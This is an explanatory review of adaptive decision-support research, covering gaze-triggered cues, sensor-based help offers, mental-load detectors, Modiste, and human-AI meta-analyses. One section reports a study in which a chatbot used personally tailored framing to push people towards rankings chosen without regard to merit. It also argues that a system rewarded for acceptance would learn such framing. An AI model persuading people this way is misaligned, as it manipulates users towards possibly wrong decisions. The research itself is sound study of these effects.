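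The eye tracker also failed for 13 of the 63 people who read with highlights. The researchers dropped five because the tracker produced too many invalid readings and eight because the recorded gaze was visibly shifted away from the text, and they reported results for the other 50. This is sensible if the aim is to learn whether highlights work when they appear at the right moment. But a newspaper could not drop those readers, and some of them would see outlines around the wrong bars. The published result therefore leaves out part of the loss from misjudgement in the formula for the gain over the best fixed display.

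People rated the highlights 4.5 out of 7 for usefulness and 4.3 for distraction. Those who triggered fewer highlights found them more distracting and confusing, perhaps because the outlines seemed to come and go without reason.

### Cueing a commander who has missed something

In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) made an even simpler inference, that a person who has not looked at a change has missed it. Twenty-five students, most in military training programmes, commanded a simulated mission to protect a convoy in hostile territory. Each student supervised three computer-simulated drone operators, using three wall displays and a touchscreen table, and could hold or reroute the convoy or reassign drones.

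An eye tracker below the main map checked whether the student looked at each important change. If three seconds passed without a look, the system added a cue:

- When the enemy destroyed a drone or attacked the convoy, a message appeared just below the map.
- When a communication link failed, its status indicator turned red.
- When an air strike was going to be late, a red box flashed on the timeline.

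If the student was already looking at the right area, nothing happened. The researchers wrote this fixed rule, and no part of it learned from data, so the three-second limit was the same for every person and event. The advantage was that anyone could check why a cue had appeared.

Every student completed one mission with the cues and one without, and half had the cues first. Twice in each mission, the researchers called the student away to do another task, as happens in real command posts. The performance score ran from 0 to 100, with half the weight on the convoy's remaining health, 35 per cent on time and 15 per cent on reporting late strikes.

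Students scored significantly higher with the cues than without them (p = 0.013). Judging from the test statistic, the average gain was a little over half the standard deviation of the difference between a student's scores on the two missions. But the gain appeared only among students who did the mission without cues first (p < 0.001). Those who had the cues first scored about the same in both missions (p = 0.77).

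Jei and colleagues suggest that the cues work best for people who already know the task, but a practice effect would produce the same pattern even if the cues helped everyone equally. If the cues improve performance by *c* and having already done one mission improves it by *p*, students who had the cues second would appear to gain *c* + *p* from them, and students who had the cues first would appear to gain *c* − *p*. If *c* − *p* is close to zero, *c* and *p* are about equal, and half of the large gain among students who had the cues second came from practice. The cues would still have helped, by about as much as one mission's experience. The researchers recommend a follow-up that gives each person only one condition, which would settle the question.

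After the experiment, 88 per cent of the students said they had not noticed the cues. The researchers take this as a sign that the cues were unobtrusive and suggest that people may have used them unconsciously. The interview question was whether anything had differed between the two missions, so a simpler possibility is that students read the messages and acted on them without realising that the other mission lacked them. Several students did describe acting on the messages. One said that when they saw that a drone was down, they would check the map to see whether it had been covering a critical area.

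The other measurements do not show how the cues worked. Students with cues spent less time looking at the convoy's health bar, a median of 13.2 seconds against 19.0. Jei and colleagues think students without cues checked the bar more because their convoys were taking more damage. If so, their worse performance caused the difference in gaze. That difference also came from one of 16 comparisons of eye movements, only two of which reached significance. Time to the first decision after an interruption did not differ significantly between the groups.

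This experiment also lacked a comparison with a fixed display, which would show the same message after every important event whether or not the commander had looked. The students without the system received none of these cues, so the experiment does not show that a fixed display would be worse. Tracking gaze is useful here only if unneeded messages do harm. They may well do so in a busy control room, since people learn to ignore alarms about things they already know, but two missions of about 20 minutes are too short to find out.

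People regularly fail to notice things they are looking straight at. When a commander does this, the rule counts the look and gives no cue. The rule also triggers cues that a commander can't see because they are facing another wall display. The researchers are testing sounds for that case.

### Offering help when the body shows strain

*Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that tried to detect when survey respondents were struggling and offer them an explanation unprompted. People taking online surveys rarely ask for help. Fewer than 10 per cent typically open optional explanations, according to earlier research that the paper cites. In the experiment, 32 people answered general-knowledge questions, such as how a turbocharger works, each with five possible answers.

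Two electrodes on the fingers measured skin conductance, which rises with sweat and so with stress or effort. The browser recorded how often the mouse pointer changed vertical direction, how often it hovered for more than half a second, and for how long. One simple linear model estimated mental load from skin conductance and another from the mouse data. Both models also used each question's difficulty, classed as easy or difficult by how many people usually get it right. The system adjusted both models to each person's ratings of mental effort on a first block of 20 questions, which they answered without help.

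The system then took the higher of the two estimates and, if it exceeded a threshold, showed a box offering help. Anyone who accepted could select part of the question, and a small language model, Llama 2, would explain it.

The threshold started at 12 and moved after every question:

| What happened | Change in threshold |
|---|---|
| No help offered, right answer | +1 |
| No help offered, wrong answer | −4 |
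| Help accepted, right answer | −1 |
| Help accepted, wrong answer | −2 |
| Help declined, right answer | +4 |
| Help declined, wrong answer | +2 |

A lower threshold makes the system offer help more readily. Suppose the threshold is 12 and someone's estimated load on a question is 10. The system offers no help, and the person gets the question wrong. The threshold then drops to 8, so an estimated load of 9 on the next question triggers an offer.

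Each person answered three blocks of 20 questions in random order, one under this rule and two under altered versions of it. In the first altered version, which the researchers regard as random help, the system changed the threshold by a random amount within the same range. In the second, which they regard as deliberately mistimed help, it reversed every change, so a wrong answer without help made help less likely.

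| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| First block, no help | 41% |
| Well-timed help | 62% |
| Randomly timed help | 55% |
| Mistimed help | 51% |

Well-timed help was significantly better than random help (p = 0.008) or mistimed help (p < 0.001). People also reported less effort with it and rated the system as more efficient and dependable.

### How much of the gain came from timing

The overall improvement was 21 percentage points, from 41% to 62%. Randomly timed help produced 14 of those points, or two thirds, and the timing rule added the other 7. Compared with mistimed help, the rule added 11 points, and having help accounted for the other 10.

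Even the part of the effect credited to having help is uncertain, because the block without help always came first. Practice, fatigue and familiarity with the set-up could therefore also explain the difference between that block and the others. Practice probably matters less for general knowledge than for commanding a convoy, but a randomly placed block without help would have been easy to add.

The 7 points credited to timing have a different problem. People got more help under the well-timed rule as well as better-timed help.

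| Average per block of 20 questions | Well-timed | Random | Mistimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers of help | 14.0 | 11.2 | 11.5 |
| Explanations accepted | 9.8 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Extra correct answers, compared with the first block | 4.2 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Extra correct answers per explanation accepted | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

The last two rows are calculated from the published averages. Each accepted explanation was worth about the same under the well-timed rule as under the random one. At the random rule's rate of 0.41, the three additional explanations would account for about 6 of the 7 points. On these figures, the well-timed rule helped mainly because people accepted more explanations, and hardly at all because each one arrived at a better moment.

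People accepted 68 per cent of offers under the well-timed rule, 44 per cent under the random one and 39 per cent under the mistimed one. Liu and colleagues would attribute the difference to better timing, which is a fair reading. But the well-timed rule would raise acceptance even if the sensors recorded nothing useful, because it offers more help to people who accept it and soon stops asking people who don't want it. The rule therefore adapts to how much help each person wants, which doesn't require electrodes.

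The mistimed version is an even worse guide to the value of timing, because reversing the rule makes the threshold keep moving in one direction. For the person in the earlier example, whose first wrong answer came without help, the reversed rule raises the threshold from 12 to 16. If the next answer is also wrong, the threshold rises to 20, and help is almost never offered. For other people the threshold keeps falling, and they get offers constantly. The published figures fit this pattern. The median person received 16 offers in the mistimed block but the average was 11.5, so a minority must have received very few. One participant described waiting for help that never came.

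Two more groups would have isolated the contribution of the sensors. One would keep the threshold rule but replace the sensor readings with random numbers, and the other would be offered help on every question. The well-timed system already offered help on 14 of the 20 questions, which is not far from offering it every time, and 30 of the 32 people in the study did not find the offers disruptive. Liu and colleagues say that their results are not evidence about help that is always available.

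The rule also learns from whether each answer was right. In a quiz this is known at once, but a doctor choosing a treatment or a manager choosing a supplier may not find out for months, if ever. Without that feedback, its strongest signal, a decision-support system would have to rely on the body signals alone, which were rather weak here. Even under the well-timed rule, the system's estimates of whether people had needed help matched their own statements only 61 per cent of the time.

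### Why load detectors fail in new settings

A model that estimates mental load from body signals is trained on people doing particular tasks, in the hope that it will also work for other tasks. The most thorough recent test of this is *REVELIO* (Oppelt, Foltyn and colleagues, 2025), which combines 96 recording sessions from 83 people. In each session, the person did a laboratory memory task called the n-back and either drove in a simulator or played two video games. In the n-back, people watch a series of symbols and respond when the current one matches the one a set number of steps earlier. The games were *Overcooked! 2*, a fast-paced cooking game, and *Hogwarts Legacy*, in which players flew a broom through rings.

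The researchers recorded heart activity, sweat, muscle tension, breathing, skin temperature, eye movements, pupil size and facial expressions. They trained neural networks to tell easy versions of each task from hard ones, and always tested them on people whose data was not used in training. Scores are on the AUROC scale used for the hospital models, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

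| Task used for testing | Network trained on the same task | Network trained on all the other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Memory task | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| *Overcooked! 2* | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| *Hogwarts Legacy* | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Driving | 0.88 | 0.41 |

The networks' scores fell slightly on the memory task and the games. On driving, the score fell below 0.5, which is worse than guessing, because the network tended to rate easy driving as more demanding than hard driving.

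Part of the reason is that the same signal means different things in different tasks. Pupil size alone scored 0.80 on the memory task, where people sit still and look at symbols in steady light, but 0.64 in driving, where the light on the eye changes and the gaze moves constantly. Eye movements scored 0.83 in driving but close to chance when people did the memory task on its own. Drivers look around more in heavy traffic, so a network can learn to treat looking around as a sign of load, but it means very little in a memory task.

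The networks also learn features of the recording set-up. The driving and gaming participants did the same memory task, but at different times and with a slightly different set-up. Predictions from facial expressions scored 0.85 on this task for the driving participants and 0.54 for the gaming participants. Memory can't explain that gap, and Oppelt and colleagues suspect camera framing and lighting. A simple model could also tell from a network's internal features which group a person belonged to, with a score of around 0.8. Training on one group and testing on the other lowered the networks' scores on the same memory task by between 0.09 and 0.22.

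A third reason is that the researchers labelled recordings by task difficulty, because no instrument measures load directly. For driving and *Hogwarts Legacy*, the "low load" recordings were all of people resting or doing a baseline activity. A network can therefore score well on these tasks by detecting, for example, that someone is driving, without learning how hard the drive is. On the memory task, the difficulty label correlated at 0.69 with people's own NASA-TLX ratings, but the network's estimate correlated at only 0.24.

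The networks got better at a new task when their training data included some recordings of other people doing that task. Training on several other tasks instead of one, or on more recordings of the same variety, did not reliably help. A network trained on everything scored 0.845 on driving, almost the same as the 0.851 scored by a network specialized for driving. A load detector for air-traffic controllers will therefore probably require recordings of controllers in the rooms where they work.

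### When the detector is confidently wrong

An adaptive display could reduce the errors caused by a poor detector by adapting only when the detector's confidence is high. In the trading experiment, switching to the single-value model would have been worthwhile only when the detector reported at least 88 per cent confidence that the news was clear. This works if the detector is calibrated, meaning that it is right about 88 per cent of the time when it reports 88 per cent confidence.

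Oppelt and colleagues measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For driving, the gap was 0.07 when the network had trained on driving and 0.45 when it had not. A network that typically reported 95 per cent confidence but was right half the time would have a gap of 0.45. So the safeguard fails in the same situations as the detector, and the network's confidence scores do not reveal the failure. The only way to discover the problem is to test the network on labelled recordings from the new setting.

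Even the networks trained on all the tasks misclassified about 25 per cent of recordings at the standard cut-off. In the comparison of tables and graphs, a system that chose the wrong display 22 per cent of the time would have lost all the benefit of adapting.

False alarms are a bigger problem in real work, because overload is rarer than in a laboratory, where hard and easy tasks are roughly balanced. Suppose a controller is overloaded 10 per cent of the time, and the detector catches 75 per cent of those moments and wrongly flags 25 per cent of the others. Every 100 readings would then produce an average of 7.5 correct alarms and 22.5 false ones, so three quarters of the changes to the display would come at the wrong time.

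The networks were also slow, because they classified 40 seconds of recording at a time and updated every 20 seconds. One type of network scored 0.74 with five seconds of recording, 0.79 with 40 and 0.82 with 90. Oppelt and colleagues conclude that such detectors suit slow decisions, such as when to schedule a break or hand a task to a colleague, but not decisions about a single warning. The convoy experiment's three-second rule could be fast because it depended only on where people had looked.

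These results are relevant to plans to connect body signals to chatbots. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Attention-Aware Large Language Models*, proposes a chatbot that reads a wearable brain-activity sensor and an eye tracker, sorts the user into one of five states every second, and changes its answers accordingly. It would give highly attentive users long technical explanations, overloaded users short bullet points, and distracted users a bold question with pulsing icons. The paper describes a plan and has no results yet.

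In that plan, ten students would supply the training data, and each attention state would come mostly from a different task: reading a technical passage for high attention, repeatedly copying out the same sentence for dropping attention, and timed arithmetic while memorising words for overload. A classifier could do well on this data just by recognising the task, but it would then be used on people chatting about decisions and debates, which resembles none of the three. Zhang plans to check the labels by asking people about their attention every minute or so, which should help a little. The pulsing icons would also cause a problem, because they are meant to attract the eye and the system would use eye movements to decide what to do next.

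The planned evaluation compares the adaptive chatbot with an ordinary one whose answers don't respond to the sensors. As with the chart highlights, the comparison could use a better fixed design, such as concise answers with an option to read more, which might suit nearly everyone.

### What the sensors reveal

Displays of this kind collect information that people can't easily withhold. Survey respondents can leave a question blank, but they can't decide not to sweat or hesitate over it. Oppelt and colleagues restrict access to their recordings because, they note, body signals cannot be fully anonymised and are not under a person's conscious control, so even research data with the names removed could be misused. Liu and colleagues point out that nearly all online survey platforms can already record mouse movements, and that some survey panels have begun to connect respondents' smartwatches.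 This makes their system easier to deploy, but it also means that sensing could arrive without any visible equipment that might prompt people to ask about consent.

The amount of data a system needs depends on what it infers. The convoy rule needs only whether the commander looked within three seconds of each event, and the computer could delete the gaze recording immediately. A load detector needs a continuous stream of data from the eyes, heart or skin, and must be calibrated to each person. People who let it record them longest contribute most to improving it.

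Even a small fact, such as whether a commander noticed a change in time, can be sensitive at work. A log of missed changes would help designers improve the cues, but it would also record the commander's lapses, so whoever runs the control room would have to decide who may read it.

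## Choosing which form of AI help to show each person

The skin-conductance experiment adapted when to offer help, but the help was always an explanation from a language model. A system can also choose what to show, such as a model's answer, other people's opinions or nothing. Showing nothing is a serious option because people who receive AI advice often do worse than the AI would alone.

### People with AI against the better of the two

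Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and people working with the AI. They compared results across tasks using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

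That second comparison works like the comparison with the best fixed display. If an AI is more accurate than the staff, an organisation could use its answers alone, so combining the two is justified on accuracy only if the combination is more accurate than the AI. Law, safety or the harm from rare mistakes may still be reasons to keep a person in charge.

In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the numbers.

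| | Experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 | Generative AI, to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Against people alone | +0.64 (370 results) | +0.53 (1,955 results) |
| Against the better of the two | −0.23 (370 results) | −0.35 (171 results) |

The gap does not seem to have closed as AI improved, but these figures don't show that it has widened. The uncertainty ranges for −0.23 and −0.35 overlap, and without outlying experiments the newer figure shrinks to −0.20. Also, people checked the agents' work on only 30 papers for each stage.

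In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Combinations also did worse than the better of the two alone when people chose between set options (*g* = −0.27), which is what most decision support is for. They may have done slightly better when people created something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19, not clearly different from zero).

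Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with two tasks from an experiment by Cabrera and others, in which the AI was equally accurate.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People would get the hotel result by taking the AI's answer on a random 78 per cent of reviews and their own on the rest. On the bird task, randomly mixing answers that are 81 and 73 per cent accurate can't produce 90 per cent accuracy, so people must have been good at telling which of the AI's answers to accept. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when the AI is wrong.

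Overreliance is following advice when it is wrong, and underreliance is ignoring it when it is right. Designers have tried to reduce both by showing the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer. In the 2024 analysis, neither made a significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with a larger improvement over people alone, but Vaccaro and colleagues report no such link when the comparison is with the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

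Splitting the work between people and AI looks more promising. In the newer data, combinations did better on both comparisons when each handled different parts of a task (p = 0.005 and p = 0.031). The researchers treat this as exploratory because they tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests. In medicine, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians using a language model did not consistently beat the model alone. The quality of clinical documents improved, but factual error rates stayed at roughly 26 to 36 per cent.

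### How Modiste chooses

A system could show AI advice only in the cases where it helps a particular person. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023; published at AAAI 2025) presents Modiste, a system that does this for people it knows nothing about in advance. For each item, Modiste picks a form of help, the person answers, and the system records whether the answer was right. It treats the choice as a bandit problem, like the choice of website designs for BT, but the reward is a correct answer instead of a sale.

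Let $\hat r_a(x)$ be the estimated chance that this person gets item $x$ wrong with help $a$. One version of Modiste chooses

$$a^*(x) = \arg\min_a \left[\hat r_a(x) - \alpha \sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1} x}\right]$$

Here $x$ is a short list of numbers describing the item, and $A_a$ is a running tally of the items already shown with help $a$. The square root is an exploration bonus. Like the extra credit in the Gittins index, it is large when the person has seen help $a$ with few similar items. The system subtracts it because the goal is the lowest error rate. If every item had the same one-number description, $x = 1$, the bonus would be 1 before any trials, 0.5 after three and 0.33 after eight. The setting $\alpha$ sets the weight of the bonus and was 1 in the experiments.

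This version assumes, perhaps wrongly, that error rates follow a weighted sum of the item's numbers. The other version, which usually did better, places every item on a map where similar items lie close together, then finds the eight past items nearest to the new one. For each form of help, it estimates the error rate as the share of those neighbours that the person got wrong, with no weighted sum or bonus. The first 25 choices are random. After that, the system picks the form of help with the lowest estimate 90 per cent of the time and a random one otherwise.

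Suppose the new item is a blurry photograph, and these are the person's answers on the eight most similar photographs (the figures are invented).

| Help shown | Past answers | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | wrong, wrong, right | 0.67 |
| A model's prediction | right, right, wrong | 0.33 |
| Labels from other people | right, wrong | 0.50 |

The model's prediction has the lowest estimate, so the system shows it with a probability of about 93 per cent, including the times it is chosen at random. If the person gets the photograph wrong, that answer joins the eight neighbours when a similar photograph comes up, and an old answer drops out. If the old answer was a wrong one given without help, all three estimates become 0.50, so after a single mistake the model's prediction no longer has a lower estimate than the other two options.

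Bhatt and colleagues also considered the cost of help, since a senior doctor's time costs more than a model's prediction. Their original method minimises $\lambda \hat r_a(x) + (1-\lambda)c_a$, where $c_a$ is the cost of help $a$ on a scale from 0 to 1 and $\lambda$ is the weight on accuracy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model's prediction leaves a 20 per cent chance of error and costs 0.1, while a senior doctor leaves a 12 per cent chance and costs 0.5. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the prediction scores 0.190 and the doctor 0.158, so the system calls the doctor. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the scores are 0.180 and 0.196, so it shows the prediction.

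### Blurred animals

Bandit algorithms often need thousands of trials, but pilot tests suggested that online participants could manage only about 100 images or 60 questions. Bhatt and colleagues recruited 80 people, 30 for images and 50 for questions, and randomly assigned them to different policies.

In the image task, participants named the animal in each of 100 small photographs, 20 for each of five animals. The researchers designed the task so that each form of help suited different animals. They blurred all the photographs except those of birds, and simulated a model that was right only about cats and deer. The third form of help showed how about 50 earlier participants had labelled the picture.

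| Animal | Photograph | Model's prediction | Other people's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | clear | wrong | uninformative |
| Cats and deer | blurred | right | uninformative |
| Horses and frogs | blurred | wrong | informative |

No fixed form of help could do well here, so this tests whether Modiste can find a crossover that the researchers built in, and it did. By the end of the session, people using either version of Modiste made fewer mistakes than people who never got help, always saw the prediction or always saw the labels. They also did better than people under a policy that chose help by the item but treated all users alike. For the nearest-neighbour version, all these differences were significant (p < 0.001), though each policy had only five people.

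Bhatt and colleagues also simulated users, using error rates from 20 pilot participants. The table shows, for simulated users who needed different help on different items, how many percentage points their error rate was above the lowest possible for them.

| Policy | Images | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never help | 50 | 22 |
| Always show the model's answer | 35 | 12 |
| Always show other people's labels | 27 | not offered |
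| One policy for everyone | 15 | 12 |
| Modiste, weighted-sum version | 19 | 7 |
| Modiste, nearest-neighbour version | 8 | 5 |

On images, Modiste's best version beats the best fixed form of help by 19 points. Of those, 12 come from matching help to the item, which a single policy for everyone also does, and 7 come from personalising. Even the 7 may overstate the value of personalising, because the real image task was designed so that the best help for each animal was the same for nearly everyone. The single policy probably fell short because it had learned from just ten people.

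The figures also describe only the last ten of 100 trials, after most of the learning. During the 25 random trials, a simulated user's error rate would be about 37 points above the lowest possible, which is the average for the three fixed policies. If the nearest-neighbour version then dropped straight to 8 points, the user would make about 15 avoidable mistakes over the whole session. They would make the same number with the policy for everyone, and 27 with the best fixed form of help. Personalising would lead to fewer mistakes than the policy for everyone only in a longer session.

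The system also benefited from the map of images, which came from a network trained to recognise these animals. That network was right 89.5 per cent of the time, so a picture's position on the map nearly revealed the answer. Choosing when to show the prediction meant for deer therefore largely amounts to recognising deer. When a classifier is this accurate, showing its answer directly may work better than using it to choose between weaker forms of help.

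### Quiz questions, where personalising added nothing

The question task was a fairer test. Fifty people answered 60 multiple-choice questions, 15 each on elementary mathematics, biology, computer science and US foreign policy. The only help was a language model's answer. The model was right on 89 per cent of the questions in biology, 87 per cent in foreign policy and 91 per cent in computer science. In mathematics, where the researchers had deliberately weakened it, it was right on 29 per cent.

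People using Modiste did better than people without help (p < 0.01), but no better on average than people who always saw the model's answer. With ten people per policy, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Modiste's results varied less from person to person, and it learned different policies for different people. One participant who was strong in mathematics and foreign policy mostly got no help in those subjects.

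Most participants did better with the language model than without it, so choosing the form of help for each person could add little. Participants could also ignore the model's answers. Copying every answer would have scored 74 per cent, but one participant reported noticing that the AI struggled with mathematics and not following it there. A person who does this gets most of the benefit of an adaptive system from a fixed one. Others were less careful, and one wrote that "sometime I trusted it too much, instead of thinking the answer through".

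Bhatt and colleagues scored how sensibly people relied on help by counting how often they agreed with it when it was right and disagreed when it was wrong. On the questions, people with higher scores made fewer mistakes with Modiste (correlations of −0.47 and −0.59 for its two versions). The researchers conclude that Modiste worked less well for people who relied on help badly. But much of this correlation is automatic, because anyone who rejects a right answer or accepts a wrong one has made a mistake.

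The feedback after each question may also have narrowed the gap between policies by teaching people when to trust the model. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which people learned the right answer. When the AI explained its advice, people who got feedback tended to do better with the AI than the better of human or AI alone (*g* = 0.30), and people without feedback tended to do worse (*g* = −0.31). None of the studies randomly assigned feedback, so other differences between the experiments could explain this result.

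Like the skin-conductance system, Modiste depends on such feedback, so it suits only work where the right answer arrives soon. Its policy might also need relearning when the language model changes. The reason to withhold help in mathematics was a weakness that a current model would not have on elementary questions.

Withholding help also takes a choice away from the user. Bhatt and colleagues note that an organisation may have to justify barring someone from an AI tool, and that it could use the same records to track its staff. They suggest milder versions, such as hiding the AI's answer until the person clicks to see it. Someone who knows when the AI is unreliable would lose little under that design, but a person who always clicks would still see every answer.

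### Personalising the argument

Modiste varies which help people get and measures how well it works by whether they answer correctly. A chatbot can personalise its advice more subtly, by changing its tone or arguments but not its recommendation. Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, compared six ways of explaining an AI's decision, such as a loan refusal, and found that people's ratings of them depended on the person, their cognitive load and the situation.

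*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, September 2026) tested whether personalised advice changes decisions. In the study, 240 people with some investing experience ranked three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, using real figures with the companies' names hidden. They then discussed the ranking with a chatbot built on GPT-5.4 and ranked the companies again.

The chatbot argued for a ranking that had nothing to do with merit. Within each group of 60, the researchers rotated through all six possible orders, so the chatbot argued for each order with ten people. It followed the same six-stage argument and used the same evidence with everyone. Two things varied independently, giving four groups:

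- **Style.** The chatbot either matched its manner, such as its tone and length of reply, to the participant's answers on a personality questionnaire, or spoke plainly.
- **Framing.** It either tied its arguments to the participant's circumstances and values, such as their job, income and household, or left these out.

The researchers measured movement towards the chatbot as the drop in distance between a participant's ranking and the chatbot's. They calculated distance by adding up how many places each company was from its place in the chatbot's ranking. Someone who starts with B, A, C when the chatbot argues for A, B, C is 2 away, because A and B are each one place off, and moves 2 by adopting the chatbot's order. The maximum distance is 4, and participants started 2.65 away on average.

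| | Changed their ranking | Average movement towards the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Plain style | 40.8% | 1.25 |
| Matched style | 53.3% | 1.22 |
| General framing | 35.0% | 0.98 |
| Personal framing | 59.2% | 1.48 |

Personal framing roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the chatbot (odds ratio 2.04). On average, people closed about 56 per cent of the distance to the chatbot with personal framing and 37 per cent without it. Matching style did not move people closer to the chatbot, and its effect on how many changed their ranking was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Participants noticed the personal framing much more easily than the matched style, so stronger style-matching might have more effect.

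Personal framing got more people to reorder the companies but didn't measurably change how strongly they favoured one over another. Participants also rated how likely they were to invest in each company on a scale from 0 to 100, and these ratings shifted towards the chatbot's ranking by about 27 points with or without the framing. No money was at stake, and participants gave their second ranking straight after the conversation.

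### Fitting the person without being right

If one of the six rankings was best for a given person, the chatbot argued for it only one time in six, so moving towards the chatbot's ranking was no sign of a better decision. Rahman and colleagues deliberately chose companies for which several rankings were defensible. Their experiment therefore measures persuasion and can't show whether personal framing makes people accept wrong advice more readily than right advice.

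The hotel and bird tasks give a rough idea of the possible consequences. Let *q* be the AI's accuracy, *p* the person's accuracy alone, and *f* the share of cases in which the person follows the AI. If people choose those cases without regard to whether the AI is right, their accuracy is

$$f q + (1-f)p$$

Persuading people to follow the AI in another 10 per cent of cases changes their accuracy by 0.1 × (*q* − *p*), where *q* is the AI's accuracy and *p* is their own. On hotel reviews, where the AI was right 73 per cent of the time and people 55 per cent, they would gain 1.8 percentage points. On birds, where the AI was right 73 per cent of the time and people 81 per cent, they would lose 0.8 points, and could lose much more if the persuasion also made them worse at spotting the AI's mistakes. Personal framing would then help people who rely on the AI too little and worsen overreliance in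 everyone else.

User surveys would probably miss this. People who got personal framing rated the chatbot no more correct, trustworthy, intelligent or likeable than other participants did. They reported being more influenced by it (5.20 against 4.46 on a seven-point scale), but still moved their rankings towards the chatbot's. People whose first ranking was further from the chatbot's moved further towards it, partly because they had more room to move, even though they judged its ranking less correct. Less experienced investors also tended to move more, but that difference was not significant after correction.

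What a system learns depends on its reward, as with BT's website. A system rewarded when people accept its advice would learn to use personal framing with nearly everyone, including when the advice is wrong. A follow-up experiment could measure the harm by giving people right and wrong advice on questions with known answers, with and without personal framing, and counting how often they follow each kind.

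## Decision support designed to teach as well as assist

Modiste rates a form of help by whether the person's next answer is right. A system that always supplies the correct answer would score perfectly, even if its user could not answer a similar question alone a week later. Systems meant to teach also need to be measured by how well people do afterwards without help.

### Why better answers can mean less learning

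People learn a task largely by attempting it, making mistakes and finding out why. Help that supplies the answer lets them skip this work and the learning that comes with it.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, measured this in ordinary lessons. Nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked through practice problems and then took a closed-book exam with very similar problems. Classes differed only in the help they had during practice. Some had their textbook and notes, others had a plain chatbot using OpenAI's GPT-4, and a third group had a tutor built on the same model. Teachers had supplied the tutor with the solution to each problem and common student mistakes, and its instructions were to give hints without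 giving away the answer.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Hint-giving tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

(The chatbot and tutor rows add the estimated effects to the textbook group's averages.) Both tools would have looked effective from practice scores alone. The plain chatbot raised them by 48 per cent but lowered exam scores by 17 per cent. The tutor more than doubled practice scores, but its effect on the exam was close to zero, with a plausible range from about 3 points worse to 2 points better.

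The plain chatbot may have harmed learning by teaching students wrong methods, since it solved the practice problems correctly only 51 per cent of the time, or by letting them copy its answers without thinking. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the working paper by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, favours the second explanation. The students' most common message was "What is the answer?", and the chatbot's error rate on a practice problem had little bearing on how much worse its users did on the matching exam problem. The published estimates imply that a chatbot that never made mistakes would still have lowered exam scores by about 3.5 points, and that the actual chatbot's mistakes lowered them by about another 2. Neither estimate is statistically significant by itself, so copying is more likely to be the main cause, but this is not proven.

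Students with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less than the textbook group, and those with the tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam when they had not. A user survey would therefore not have revealed the harm.

### Learning from past decisions which help to give

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried to build a system that could aim for either measure. Reinforcement learning methods choose sequences of actions to maximize reward over time. The offline kind learns from a fixed log of past decisions, so new users, unlike Modiste's, don't have to go through a period of random trials.

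The task was to decide which of two sets of exercises suited a fictional person, given their age, health, goals and preferences. A man who wants to become more flexible, for instance, does better with pilates or yoga than with running. The AI was simulated and gave the wrong advice on a set share of questions. Before each question, the system classified the situation by five things:

- whether the AI's advice on this question was right, as a stand-in for the AI's uncertainty;
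- how often the person had been right so far on the concept behind the question, such as safety or intensity;
- how well the person had done on three opening questions without help;
- which of four concepts the question tested;
- whether the person was high or low in need for cognition, a person's liking for effortful thought, which the researchers measured with a four-item questionnaire.

The concept has four values and every other variable has two, which makes 64 situations. In each one, the system could give no help, advice with an explanation, an explanation without advice, or advice on request. An explanation without advice might be that pilates supports flexibility, leaving the person to work out which set to choose.

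The reward for each answer was

$$r = (1-\lambda)\,p + \lambda\, d$$

where $p$ is 1 if the person got this question right and $d$ is 1 if they later got a test question on the same concept right without help. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 rewards accuracy now, and setting it to 1 rewards learning. The system then went through the log and updated a table of values:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big)$$

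$Q(s,a)$ is the estimated value of giving help $a$ in situation $s$, and $s'$ is the situation at the next question. The setting $\alpha$ controls how far one answer moves the estimate, and $\gamma$ controls the weight given to later rewards. When the goal was accuracy, the researchers set $\gamma$ to 0, so each value moves towards the share of right answers that this kind of help produced in this situation. If the estimate is 0.50 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, a right answer raises it to 0.55 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.45. When the goal was learning, they set $\gamma$ to 0.99, so the value of help also included later rewards. The finished policy gives whichever help has the highest value in the current situation.

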